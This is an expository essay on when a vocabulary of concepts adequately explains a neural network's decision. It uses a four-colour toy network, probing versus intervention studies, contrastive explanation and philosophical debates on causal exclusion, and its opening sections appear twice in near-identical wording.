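# When a Vocabulary of Concepts Is Adequate to Explain a Neural Network's Decision

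## What does it mean to explain a network's decision in concepts?

A concept-based explanation explains a neural network's output by naming properties of the input that a person can recognise. For example, the network labelled a picture a vehicle because the picture has wheels, or it put out STOP because the sign was red. Older methods score individual pixels or words by their influence on the output, and researchers turned to concepts largely because people find such scores hard to interpret. Concept explanations are easy to read but much harder to evaluate. An explanation can let someone predict the output perfectly even if it names a property that the network does not use, or names the right property in far too much detail. Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about what makes one description of a cause better than another, and much of their work also applies to networks.

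A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. The numbers that the inner layers compute for a given input are called the network's activations. A researcher can split the calculation in two at any layer. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input x into activations and g, the prediction head, turns those activations into an output.

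They define a concept as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between are degrees. So a concept sorts inputs independently of any network. For example, "has wheels" sorts photographs whether or not anyone trains a classifier on them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept more loosely, as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they stress that it need not have a human name. The first definition also allows for unnamed concepts, since one can show a function by examples without having a word for it.

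Researchers test whether the activations carry a concept by training a probe, a small and usually very simple model that estimates the concept's value from the activations. An explanation's vocabulary is the set of concepts it may use.

Vocabularies come from three places:

- People supply them. In TCAV, a method from 2018, the user collects examples with and without a concept and fits a probe to them.
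- Researchers discover them in a trained network. The method ICE splits activations into recurring components, and people name each component after looking at the images where it is strongest.
- Designers build them in. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then computes its decision from those predictions.

There is some evidence that concepts help people understand a network's decisions. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment by the inventors of TCAV, who trained classifiers on photographs with a caption at the bottom, such as a cab above the word "cab". Some classifiers relied on the caption and others on the object, and fifty people had to work out which a given model used. With maps of the important pixels, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. With concept scores, they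 were almost always right. But the experimenters had given them the two candidate concepts. In practice nobody knows beforehand which concepts to offer, so we also need to ask whether the ones chosen are adequate.

### A network with four colours

A toy network makes the question simple enough to work through with calculations. It receives one of four equally likely colours: scarlet, crimson, cyan or green. It outputs STOP for the two reds and GO for the other two. Its inner layer computes two numbers, called the signal and the spare here. The prediction head outputs STOP whenever the signal is above 0.5 and does not use the spare.

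| Colour | Signal | Spare | Output | Red? | Scarlet? | Scarlet or cyan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 0.9 | 1 | STOP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| crimson | 0.7 | 1 | STOP | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cyan | 0.2 | 0 | GO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| green | 0.1 | 0 | GO | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are four candidate vocabularies for explaining this network. Three contain a single concept each: {red or not}, {scarlet or not} and {scarlet or cyan}. The fourth is the exact hue, which takes four concepts, one per colour, with exactly one present at a time. Most people would immediately pick {red or not}. It is harder to say why that is the right choice in terms that would also work for a network with millions of activations and no obvious answer.

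We may want a vocabulary of concepts to predict the network's output, to contain concepts that the output depends on, and to fit, meaning that it has the right level of detail. A vocabulary that predicts the output may not meet the other two requirements, so they need to be checked separately.

### Predicting and depending

A vocabulary predicts the output if someone who knows only the concept values can work out what the network will do. For the toy network, we can count how many of the four colours they would get right. Knowing whether the colour is red, or knowing its exact hue, is enough to get all four right. Knowing only whether it is scarlet gives three, because the best guess for "not scarlet" is GO, which is wrong for crimson. Knowing only whether it is "scarlet or cyan" gives two, which is no better than chance. Completeness scores, the field's usual measure of a vocabulary, are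 a refined version of this count.

But a concept can correlate with a network's output, and so predict it, for reasons that have nothing to do with how the network works. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies animals purely by whether they are black or white. The data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, and 90% of the cats are white while 90% of the dogs are black. Knowing only that an animal is a cat, one can predict the model's output 90% of the time. Yet "cat" plays no part in the decision, so the model would classify a black cat the same way as a black dog.

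What is missing is a test of dependence, and for that one has to change something and not only watch. An intervention is a change made to one variable from outside, of a kind that can reach the effect only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls it a "surgical" change and illustrates the point with a barometer. Low pressure makes the needle drop and also brings the storm, so a low reading is good evidence of a storm. Forcing the needle down by hand does nothing to the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with X for the reading and Y for the storm,

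P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y),

where "do" marks a value that somebody has set, as opposed to one that somebody has observed.

Not every deliberate change to X counts as an intervention. If a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because they expect to, the doctor has changed whether they take the drug, but their expectations caused the recovery. An intervention must completely control X, affect Y only through X, not come from something that also influences Y by another path, and leave Y's other causes unchanged. Interventionism is the philosophical account of causation on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

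Such changes are unusually easy to make with activations. A researcher can halt the calculation, overwrite one number and let the rest run. Suppose the toy network has received scarlet. If the researcher sets the spare to 0, the output is still STOP. If the researcher then restores the spare and sets the signal to 0.2, the output changes to GO. A probe trained on the spare alone would have detected red without error, even though the spare has no effect on the output. Red affects the output through the signal.

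Real networks do this too. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), Huang and Chang trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. They then copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but swapping the activations did change the answer. For example, when a patch showed the same shape in a two-object image and a one-object image, copying its middle-layer activations from the first run into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2. So someone who used probe accuracy to find the layers where these patches affect the answer would have picked the wrong ones.

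This result comes from one network and very artificial images, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of it preliminary. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can find in it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, to split what a probe picks up into separate features. Removing the features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's true-or-false answer flipped that answer far more often than removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe.

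Neuroscientists ran into the same problem earlier. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that information about the category of an object a person is looking at is present across much of the visual system, but only some of it predicts how the person will categorise the object. They want researchers to distinguish information that is merely represented from information that later computation uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar distinction between whole explanations in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's inner steps.

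A network's output can also depend on a concept that isn't enough to predict it. The toy network's output depends on whether the colour is scarlet, since replacing scarlet with green changes the output, but a prediction based on that concept alone is wrong for crimson.

### Fixing what is to be explained

Before asking whether a vocabulary has the right level of detail, we have to settle what it is supposed to explain, which philosophers call the explanandum. The question "Why did the network output STOP?" usually has a second half that the speaker leaves out.

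Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells a story that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used. A journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed rather than earned an honest living. Garfinkel concluded that what one explains is a "state of affairs together with a definite space of alternatives to it". Miller's own example is an image classifier that correctly labels a crow. The bird's beak, feathers and feet help to explain why the classifier did not call it something quite different, but not why it said crow rather than magpie, because magpies have them too. Explaining that requires a difference between the two birds, such as the magpie's white colouring.

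Dennis Temple objected that the contrast adds nothing, because "why P rather than Q?" means only "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a slightly longer fact. Peter Lipton replied that answering the longer question would require fully explaining both P and not-Q, while the person asking wants to know only what made the difference. Temple's objection seems strong at first for the toy network, since STOP already rules out GO and mentioning GO seems to add no information.

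But suppose the network also displays its signal as a confidence score, and somebody asks why the score for scarlet was 0.9 rather than 0.7. "Red" doesn't answer this, because crimson is also red and gets 0.7. The answer has to be that the colour was scarlet and not crimson. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives a similar everyday example. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for both. The best concept has changed with the question, even though the input and the network have stayed the same. Lipton seems to be right about this, at least for networks. Unless a contrast is stated, there is no fact about which details are surplus. From here on, the explanandum for the toy network is STOP rather than GO, unless another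 is given.

### Fitting

Both {red or not} and the exact hue predict the output for all four colours. The output also depends on both, since changing scarlet to cyan changes the hue, the redness and the output together. The exact hue passes every test so far, but it also separates scarlet from crimson and cyan from green, and neither distinction affects whether the network outputs STOP.

Better prediction cannot fix this, because extra detail never makes the best possible prediction worse. If prediction were the only criterion, there would be no reason to stop before the finest vocabulary available. In the extreme case, the vocabulary is the complete input, pixel by pixel, which predicts the output perfectly but adds nothing to what we knew before asking for an explanation.

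Dependence in its minimal form does not settle the matter either. Interventionism requires only that *some* intervention on the concept would change the output. All four vocabularies meet that condition, including the absurd one, because changing scarlet to green makes "scarlet or cyan" absent and changes the output from STOP to GO. Woodward (2018) argues in *Explanatory Autonomy* that causal claims can all be true by this minimal standard and still differ in how well they serve an explanation. One way they differ is in proportionality, the requirement that a description of a cause include all the detail that matters to the effect and no more.

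The toy network illustrates what the minimal standard misses. If we take redness away from a scarlet input, the colour becomes cyan or green, and the output is GO either way. If we take away only "scarlet", the colour might become crimson, which still gives STOP, or it might become cyan or green, which gives GO. The explanation "it stopped because the colour was scarlet" is true, but a person who hears it will probably expect GO for crimson, which is wrong. Yeh and colleagues mention a similar case in which a model has to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Being a 4 is evidence of being even, but it is hardly the concept one would want in the explanation.

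Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that how precise an explanation should be also depends on its intended use. A safety guarantee requires a more precise explanation than crude steering does. I don't think this makes the level of detail a matter of taste.

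## What does it mean to explain a network's decision in concepts?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output by naming properties of the input that a person can recognise. For example, the explanation might be that the network labelled a picture a vehicle because the picture has wheels, or that it output STOP because a sign was red. Older methods score individual pixels or words by their influence on the output, and researchers turned to concepts largely because people find these scores hard to interpret. Concept explanations are easy to read but much harder to evaluate. An explanation can let someone predict the output perfectly and still name a property that the network does not use, or describe the right property in far too much detail. Philosophers of science disagree about what makes one description of a cause better than another, and much of that debate also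 applies to networks.

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them and passes on a new list. The numbers that the inner layers compute for a given input are called activations. A researcher can split the calculation in two at any layer. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input x into activations and g, the prediction head, turns them into an output.

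They define a concept as a function that assigns each input a number from 0 (the concept is absent) to 1 (it is present), with values in between for degrees. A concept is therefore a way of sorting inputs, defined independently of the network. For example, "has wheels" sorts photographs whether or not anyone trains a classifier on them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, define a concept more loosely as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. They stress that a concept need not have a human name. The functional definition also allows for unnamed concepts, since one can show a function by examples without having a word for it.

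To find out whether the activations carry a concept, researchers train a probe, a small and usually very simple model that estimates the concept's value from the activations. The set of concepts that an explanation may use is its vocabulary.

Vocabularies come from three places:

- People supply them. In TCAV, a method from 2018, the user collects examples with and without a concept and fits a probe to them.
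- Researchers discover them in a trained network. The method ICE splits activations into recurring components, and people name each component after looking at images where it is strong.
- Designers build them in. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then computes its decision from those predictions.

Some evidence suggests that concepts help people see what a model relies on. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment by the inventors of TCAV, who trained classifiers on photographs with a caption at the bottom, such as a cab above the word "cab". Some classifiers relied on the caption and others on the object. Fifty people then had to work out which of the two a given model relied on. With maps of the important pixels they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and with concept scores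 they were almost always right. But the experimenters had given them the two candidate concepts. In practice nobody knows beforehand which concepts to offer, which raises the question of whether a given vocabulary is adequate.

### A network with four colours

We can work through this question numerically with a toy network. The network receives one of four equally likely colours (scarlet, crimson, cyan or green) and outputs STOP for the two reds and GO for the other two. Its inner layer computes two numbers, here called the signal and the spare. The prediction head does not use the spare, and outputs STOP whenever the signal is above 0.5.

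| Colour | Signal | Spare | Output | Red? | Scarlet? | Scarlet or cyan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 0.9 | 1 | STOP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| crimson | 0.7 | 1 | STOP | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cyan | 0.2 | 0 | GO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| green | 0.1 | 0 | GO | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are four candidate vocabularies for explaining this network. Three contain a single concept each: {red or not}, {scarlet or not} and {scarlet or cyan}. The fourth is the exact hue, which amounts to four concepts, one per colour, with exactly one present at a time. Most people would pick {red or not} without thinking, but it is hard to explain why that choice is right in terms that would still work for a network with millions of activations and no obvious answer.

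We may want three things from a vocabulary of concepts: that it predicts the network's output, that the output depends on it, and that it fits, meaning that it has the right level of detail. Showing that a vocabulary predicts the output does not establish the other two.

### Predicting and depending

A vocabulary predicts the output if someone who knows only the concept values can work out what the network will do. For the toy network, we can measure this by counting how many of the four colours that person would get right. Someone who knows whether the colour is red gets all four right, as does someone who knows the exact hue. Someone who knows only whether it is scarlet gets three right, because the best guess for "not scarlet" is GO, which is wrong for crimson. Someone who knows only whether it is "scarlet or cyan" gets two right, which is no better than guessing at random. Completeness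 scores, a common measure of a vocabulary, are a refined version of this count.

A concept can, however, correlate with a network's output, and so predict it, for reasons that have nothing to do with how the network works. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies animals purely by whether they are black or white. The data contain as many cats as dogs, and 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. Anyone who knows only whether an animal is a cat can then predict the model's output 90% of the time. But the model doesn't use the concept "cat" in its decision, and would treat a black cat the same as a black dog.

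What is missing is a test of dependence, and for that one has to change something and not only watch. An intervention is a change made to one variable from outside, of a kind that can reach the effect only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls it a "surgical" change and uses the example of a barometer. Low pressure makes the needle drop and also brings the storm, so a low reading is good evidence of a storm. Forcing the needle down by hand does nothing to the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with X for the reading and Y for the storm,

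P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y),

where "do" marks a value that somebody has set, as opposed to one that somebody has observed.

Interventionism, a philosophical view of causation, holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention must completely control X, affect Y only through X, and leave Y's other causes unchanged. It also must not come from something that influences Y by another path. If a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because they expect to, the doctor has changed whether they take the drug, but this is not a proper intervention because it affects recovery through the patients' expectations rather than through the drug.

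Such changes are unusually easy to make to activations, because a researcher can pause the calculation, overwrite one number and let the rest run. Suppose the toy network has received scarlet. Setting the spare to 0 leaves the output at STOP, while restoring the spare and setting the signal to 0.2 changes the output to GO. Red therefore affects the output through the signal, not the spare. Yet a probe trained on the spare alone would have detected red without error.

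Real networks show the same gap. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. They then copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly but the swaps did change the answer, so ranking the layers by probe accuracy would have picked out the wrong ones. For example, copying a shape's middle-layer activations from a run on a two-object image into a run on a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the patch showed the same shape in both images.

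This result comes from one network on very artificial images, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of it preliminary. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use what a probe can find in it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Its experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, to split what a probe picks up into separate features. Removing the features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's true-or-false answer flipped that answer substantially more often than removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe.

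Neuroscientists ran into the same problem earlier. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recall that information about an object's category is present across much of the human visual system, but only some of it predicts how the person will categorise the object. They want researchers to distinguish the information a system merely holds from the information its later computations use. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar distinction between whole explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's inner steps.

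An output can also depend on a concept without being predictable from that concept alone. The toy network's output depends on whether the colour is scarlet, since replacing scarlet with green changes it, but a prediction based only on whether the colour is scarlet is wrong for crimson.

### Fixing the explanandum

Before asking whether a vocabulary has the right level of detail, we have to settle what it is supposed to explain, which philosophers call the explanandum. People who ask "Why did the network output STOP?" usually leave out the second half of the question.

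*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells a story used by the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed anything at all. Garfinkel concluded that what we explain is a "state of affairs together with a definite space of alternatives to it". Miller's own example is an image classifier that correctly labels a crow. The bird's beak, feathers and feet are a fair answer to why the label was "crow", but they don't explain why it was "crow" rather than "magpie", because magpies have them too. That explanation requires a difference between the two birds, such as the magpie's white colouring.

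Dennis Temple objected that the contrast adds nothing, because "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a slightly longer fact. Peter Lipton replied that answering the longer question would require a full explanation of P and another of not-Q, while the person asking wants to know only what made the difference. For the toy network, Temple's objection looks strong at first, because STOP already rules out GO and mentioning GO seems to add no information.

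But suppose the network also displays its signal as a confidence score, and somebody asks why the score for scarlet was 0.9 rather than 0.7. "Red" is now a useless answer, because crimson is red too and gets 0.7. The answer has to be that the colour was scarlet and not crimson. The best concept has changed with the question, although the input and the network are the same. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives a similar everyday example. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for both. Lipton seems to be right, at least about networks, that we can't tell which details are surplus until somebody states the contrast. For the toy network the contrast will be STOP rather than GO.

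### Fitting

Both {red or not} and the exact hue predict the output for all four colours. The output also depends on both, since changing scarlet to cyan changes the hue, the redness and the output together. The exact hue therefore passes every test so far, but it also separates scarlet from crimson and cyan from green, and neither distinction affects whether the network outputs STOP.

Choosing the vocabulary that predicts best cannot fix this, because adding detail never makes the best possible prediction worse. Prediction alone therefore gives no reason to stop before the finest vocabulary available. In the extreme case, the vocabulary is the complete input, pixel by pixel, which predicts the output perfectly but doesn't help anyone understand the decision.

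Minimal dependence doesn't settle the matter either. Interventionism requires only that *some* intervention on the concept would change the output, and all four vocabularies meet that condition, including the absurd one. Changing scarlet to green makes "scarlet or cyan" absent and changes the output from STOP to GO. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, argues that causal claims can all be true by this minimal standard and still differ in how well they serve an explanation. They can differ in proportionality, the requirement that a description of a cause include all the detail that matters to the effect and no more.

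The toy network illustrates what the minimal standard misses. Removing redness from a scarlet input changes the colour to cyan or green, and the output is GO either way. Removing "scarlet" might change the colour to crimson, which still gives STOP, or to cyan or green, which gives GO. A person who hears "it stopped because the colour was scarlet" has heard something true, but will probably wrongly expect GO for crimson. Yeh and colleagues mention a similar case in which a model classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. Being a 4 is evidence that a digit is even, but it is hardly the concept one would want in the explanation.

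Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the right precision also depends on what the explanation is for. Crude steering requires less precision than a safety guarantee. The level of detail is still not a matter of taste, because the purpose determines only what is to be explained, sometimes vaguely, and the network then determines which differences between inputs matter to it. An engineer who cares only whether the car stops needs {red or not}, while one who has to know the confidence score for every colour needs the exact hue. "Scarlet or cyan" is inadequate for both.

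## Can a concept cause a decision that the activations already settle?

Once the toy network's inner layer has computed a signal of 0.9, the output will be STOP. The prediction head compares 0.9 with 0.5, and redness isn't part of the comparison. So it can seem that the activations alone cause the decision, and that "it stopped because the colour was red" cites something with no causal role. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised the same worry about minds and brains, and the replies to him apply to networks, some better than others.

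### The exclusion argument

Kim's target was non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones without being identical to them. The usual reason for denying identity is that a mental property can have many realizers, lower-level states that make it obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* uses the example of pain, which may involve very different physical states in a human and an octopus. Kim's argument against the view has three premises:

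1. The lower level fixes the higher. Two creatures cannot differ mentally without differing physically, a relation that philosophers call supervenience.
2. The lower level is causally sufficient. Whenever an arm moves, some earlier physical state was enough to make it move.
3. Effects do not systematically have two sufficient causes. Two members of a firing squad may both fire a fatal shot, but it would be strange if every human action were like that.

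If all three are true, the physical state causes the movement and the mental property plays no part in causing it. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, quotes Kim's complaint that a mental cause would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains". Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, treats the problem as a set of claims that cannot all be true, so anyone who wants to keep the claim that there are mental causes needs a principled reason to reject one of the others.

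The first two premises are safer for a network than for a brain. If the toy network registers red whenever its signal is above 0.5, the exact signal determines whether it registers red, but registering red doesn't determine the exact signal, which could be 0.7 or 0.9. It is a hypothesis that physical causes are sufficient in brains, whereas a network's output is by construction a function of its activations. Even if a language model picks its next word partly at random, its activations still determine the probability of each word. If the third premise also holds, the signal of 0.9 caused STOP and registering red caused nothing.

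The argument doesn't threaten every explanation in concepts, though. The redness of a sign belongs to the input, which causes the activations, which cause the output, and an earlier cause doesn't compete with a later one. Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* shows why treating them as competitors would rule out too many causes. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. The signal in the inner layer screens off the red sign in this sense, because a researcher who sets the signal to 0.9 gets STOP even when nothing in the input is red. But intermediate steps routinely screen off whatever led to them, so a rule against screened-off causes would leave only causes simultaneous with their effects. Yablo gives crude numbers for a rule that requires a cause to survive comparison with every rival. If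 each candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other, the chance that none survives is 56% with two candidates and 98% with five.

Two descriptions compete as causes of the decision only if they describe the same stage. At the input, "red" competes with "scarlet", and in the inner layer, "registers red" competes with "has a signal of 0.9".

The same argument applies to activations, so a researcher can't use it to reject concepts as causes and keep activations. An activation is a number that a chip stores as a pattern of voltages, and another chip may store the same number differently. The voltages fix the activation and suffice for the output, so the same premises would imply that the activation doesn't cause the output either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument threatens every property that can be physically realized in more than one way, including those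 of biology and geology. Some philosophers find this reassuring, since hardly anybody doubts that there are biological causes. Others reply that we still need to explain how such properties could be causes.

The third premise also looks doubtful for this kind of case. List and Menzies point out in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that a firing squad involves two causes that could have occurred separately. We can sensibly ask whether the victim would have died if only one of the two had fired, but not whether the network would have stopped if its signal had been 0.9 without its registering red, because that state is impossible. Systematic double causation is hard to believe because two independent processes would always have to arrive at the same result by coincidence, but here there is only one process.

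### Red and scarlet

Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates, meaning a more specific way of being red. Yablo (1992) argued that mental properties relate to physical ones in the same way, and so do not compete with them as causes. In his best-known example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but few people would conclude that its being red was irrelevant.

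Yablo's later paper explains why the two properties do not compete by treating the less specific one as part of the more specific one, just as driving home is part of speeding home. A whole does not pre-empt its parts, so if a pigeon pecks only at patches that are both red and round, we still count a patch's redness as relevant to the peck.

The usual objection is that minds and brains don't fit the model. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, relies on Eric Funkhouser's analysis, which requires a determinable and its determinates to vary along exactly the same dimensions. Red things vary in hue, brightness and saturation, and a particular red is a point in that three-dimensional space. But a mental state and its physical realizer may vary along different dimensions. For instance, a pain varies in intensity, while a pattern of firing varies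 in which neurons fire and when. List and Menzies add that nothing could be scarlet without being red, whereas physicalists often claim only that brains fix minds in worlds physically like ours, because they don't want to say that dualism is a logical contradiction.

These objections matter less for the toy network. At its input, the concepts are a determinable and its determinate. Inside, a signal of 0.9 is a specific way of having a signal above 0.5, and both descriptions use the same dimension. The full inner state, a signal of 0.9 with a spare of 1, fails Funkhouser's test because the spare adds a dimension. But that state includes registering red, just as being red and round includes being red, and Yablo's account in terms of parts also covers that case.

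Yablo's reply doesn't apply directly to many concepts. An activation pattern is not a specific way of having wheels, for example. If "has wheels" describes the vehicle in the photograph, the wheels are an earlier cause of the activations and don't compete with them as causes of the decision. If it describes a state of the network, somebody has to specify which activation patterns count as that state. Yablo's reply then works, because each of those patterns is one way of being in the state.

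### When the choice of realizer makes no difference

List and Menzies offer a reply that doesn't depend on determinables. They take causes to be difference-makers. A property F makes a difference to G when (i) G occurs in every relevantly similar situation with F, and (ii) G does not occur in any relevantly similar situation without F. If all four colours count as relevantly similar situations, the toy network gives these results for a scarlet input:

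| Candidate cause | Effect | Does the effect always occur with it? | Is the effect always absent without it? | Difference-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | STOP | yes | yes | yes |
| scarlet | STOP | yes | no, crimson also gives STOP | no |
| red | a score of 0.9 | no, crimson gives 0.7 | yes | no |
| scarlet | a score of 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |

For STOP, the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which is the reverse of Kim's exclusion. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, and it happens when a higher-level cause would still have had its effect with some other realizer. For the confidence score, the lower-level property excludes the higher-level one, as Kim would expect. Which one excludes the other therefore depends on the particular system and effect, and no general principle about levels can settle it beforehand.

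Both properties can also be causes. List and Menzies prove that a higher-level cause doesn't exclude its realizer as a cause of the same effect whenever no relevantly similar situation has the higher-level property with a different realizer and still produces the effect. Suppose the toy network is only given scarlet and green signs. With no crimson signs to consider, the output is always GO when the colour isn't scarlet, so "red" and "scarlet" both count as causes of STOP.

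The answer therefore depends heavily on which situations we consider. In David Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals, no other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one itself. "If the colour were red, the score would be 0.9" is then true for a scarlet input just because the input is red and scores 0.9. List and Menzies let several situations count as equally similar to the actual one, so a crimson input with a different score can make the claim false. Which situations count depends on context, and for a network the natural candidates are the inputs it will receive in use. Anyone who says that a concept made the difference should say which inputs they are considering.

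List and Menzies's main scientific example resembles a probe. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. From the neurons' firing rates, a program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Very different sequences of firing can give the same rate, so List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the reach and the exact sequence did not. Accurate prediction can't establish that. Somebody would have to vary the exact sequence while keeping the rate the same, which is much easier in a network than in a monkey.

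Kim would not accept difference-making as the relevant kind of causation. He had in mind production, in which a cause brings about its effect. Production has some appeal for networks because the processor multiplies and adds particular numbers. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means being sufficient in a wide range of circumstances, then things that are obviously not causes would count as causes. For example, a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but it makes no difference to whether he does.

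That reply seems right, but List and Menzies's own account has the awkward implication that the signal's value of 0.9 did not cause STOP, even though overwriting the signal can change the output to GO. Woodward's position is easier to accept. By his minimal standard, both the exact signal and registering red are causes, and which of them explains the output better is a further question. List and Menzies's two conditions are more useful for answering that question than for deciding what counts as a cause. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, also rejects their account and develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work.

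### Holding the realizer fixed

Woodward's position assumes that we can intervene on the higher-level state, but Baumgartner argues that Woodward's original definition rules this out. An intervention on registering red has to affect the output only through registering red, and has to be independent of any cause of the output that works by another route. The exact signal is such a cause, because it is what registering red consists in on that occasion, rather than something that causes the network to register red. Nobody can change whether the network registers red without changing the signal, so no intervention on registering red is possible. By the original definition, then, registering red causes nothing.

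This version of the exclusion argument assumes less than Kim's. It requires the lower-level state to be a cause of the effect, but not to be sufficient for it. It also doesn't assume that double causation is rare, so rejecting Kim's third premise doesn't undermine it.

Leaving the signal out of the causal model, so that it includes only registering red and the output, doesn't avoid the problem under the original definition, which rules out interference from any other cause, whether or not the model includes it. Baumgartner considers limiting the definition to the variables in the model and shows that this would let in false causes. In the barometer example, low pressure might bring the storm by making air rise. If the model left out the rising air, lowering the pressure would count as an intervention on the needle under the limited definition, and the needle would count as a cause of the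 storm.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues instead that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. His amended definition allows an intervention on X to influence the effect through X or through anything X is tied to by supervenience or definition. The intervention must still be independent of the effect's other causes, which the experimenter must hold fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, describes an intervention on a higher-level variable as also changing its realizer to match. The realizer is therefore not a separate influence that could confound the experiment.

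Ordinary scientific practice supports him. Total cholesterol is the sum of high-density and low-density cholesterol, and it would make no sense to test its effect on heart disease by trying to change the total while holding both parts fixed. Likewise, nobody concludes that taking a drug has no effect on recovery because one can't give the drug while holding its chemistry fixed.

Baumgartner accepts these examples but denies that they help the non-reductive physicalist. Total cholesterol is nothing over and above its two parts, so there is no second causal route that could mislead an experimenter. Non-reductive physicalists say that mental properties are *not* reducible in this way, and some credit them with causal powers of their own. If they have such powers, a careful experimenter should worry about a separate influence from the realizer. Baumgartner also shows that no experiment could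 settle whether the mental state and its realizer both cause an action or only the realizer does. To tell these apart, someone would have to change the mental state while holding the realizer fixed, which is impossible. Woodward's amended theory always counts the mental state as a cause in such cases, but no observation supports that choice over the alternative. Woodward replies that because no intervention could distinguish the two descriptions, there is no causal difference between them.

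Philosophers still disagree about this. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that interventionism is the right way to answer Kim but thinks Woodward, List and Menzies all run into trouble over multiple realizers. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, construct what they consider the strongest interventionist exclusion argument so far, then propose a way to overcome it.

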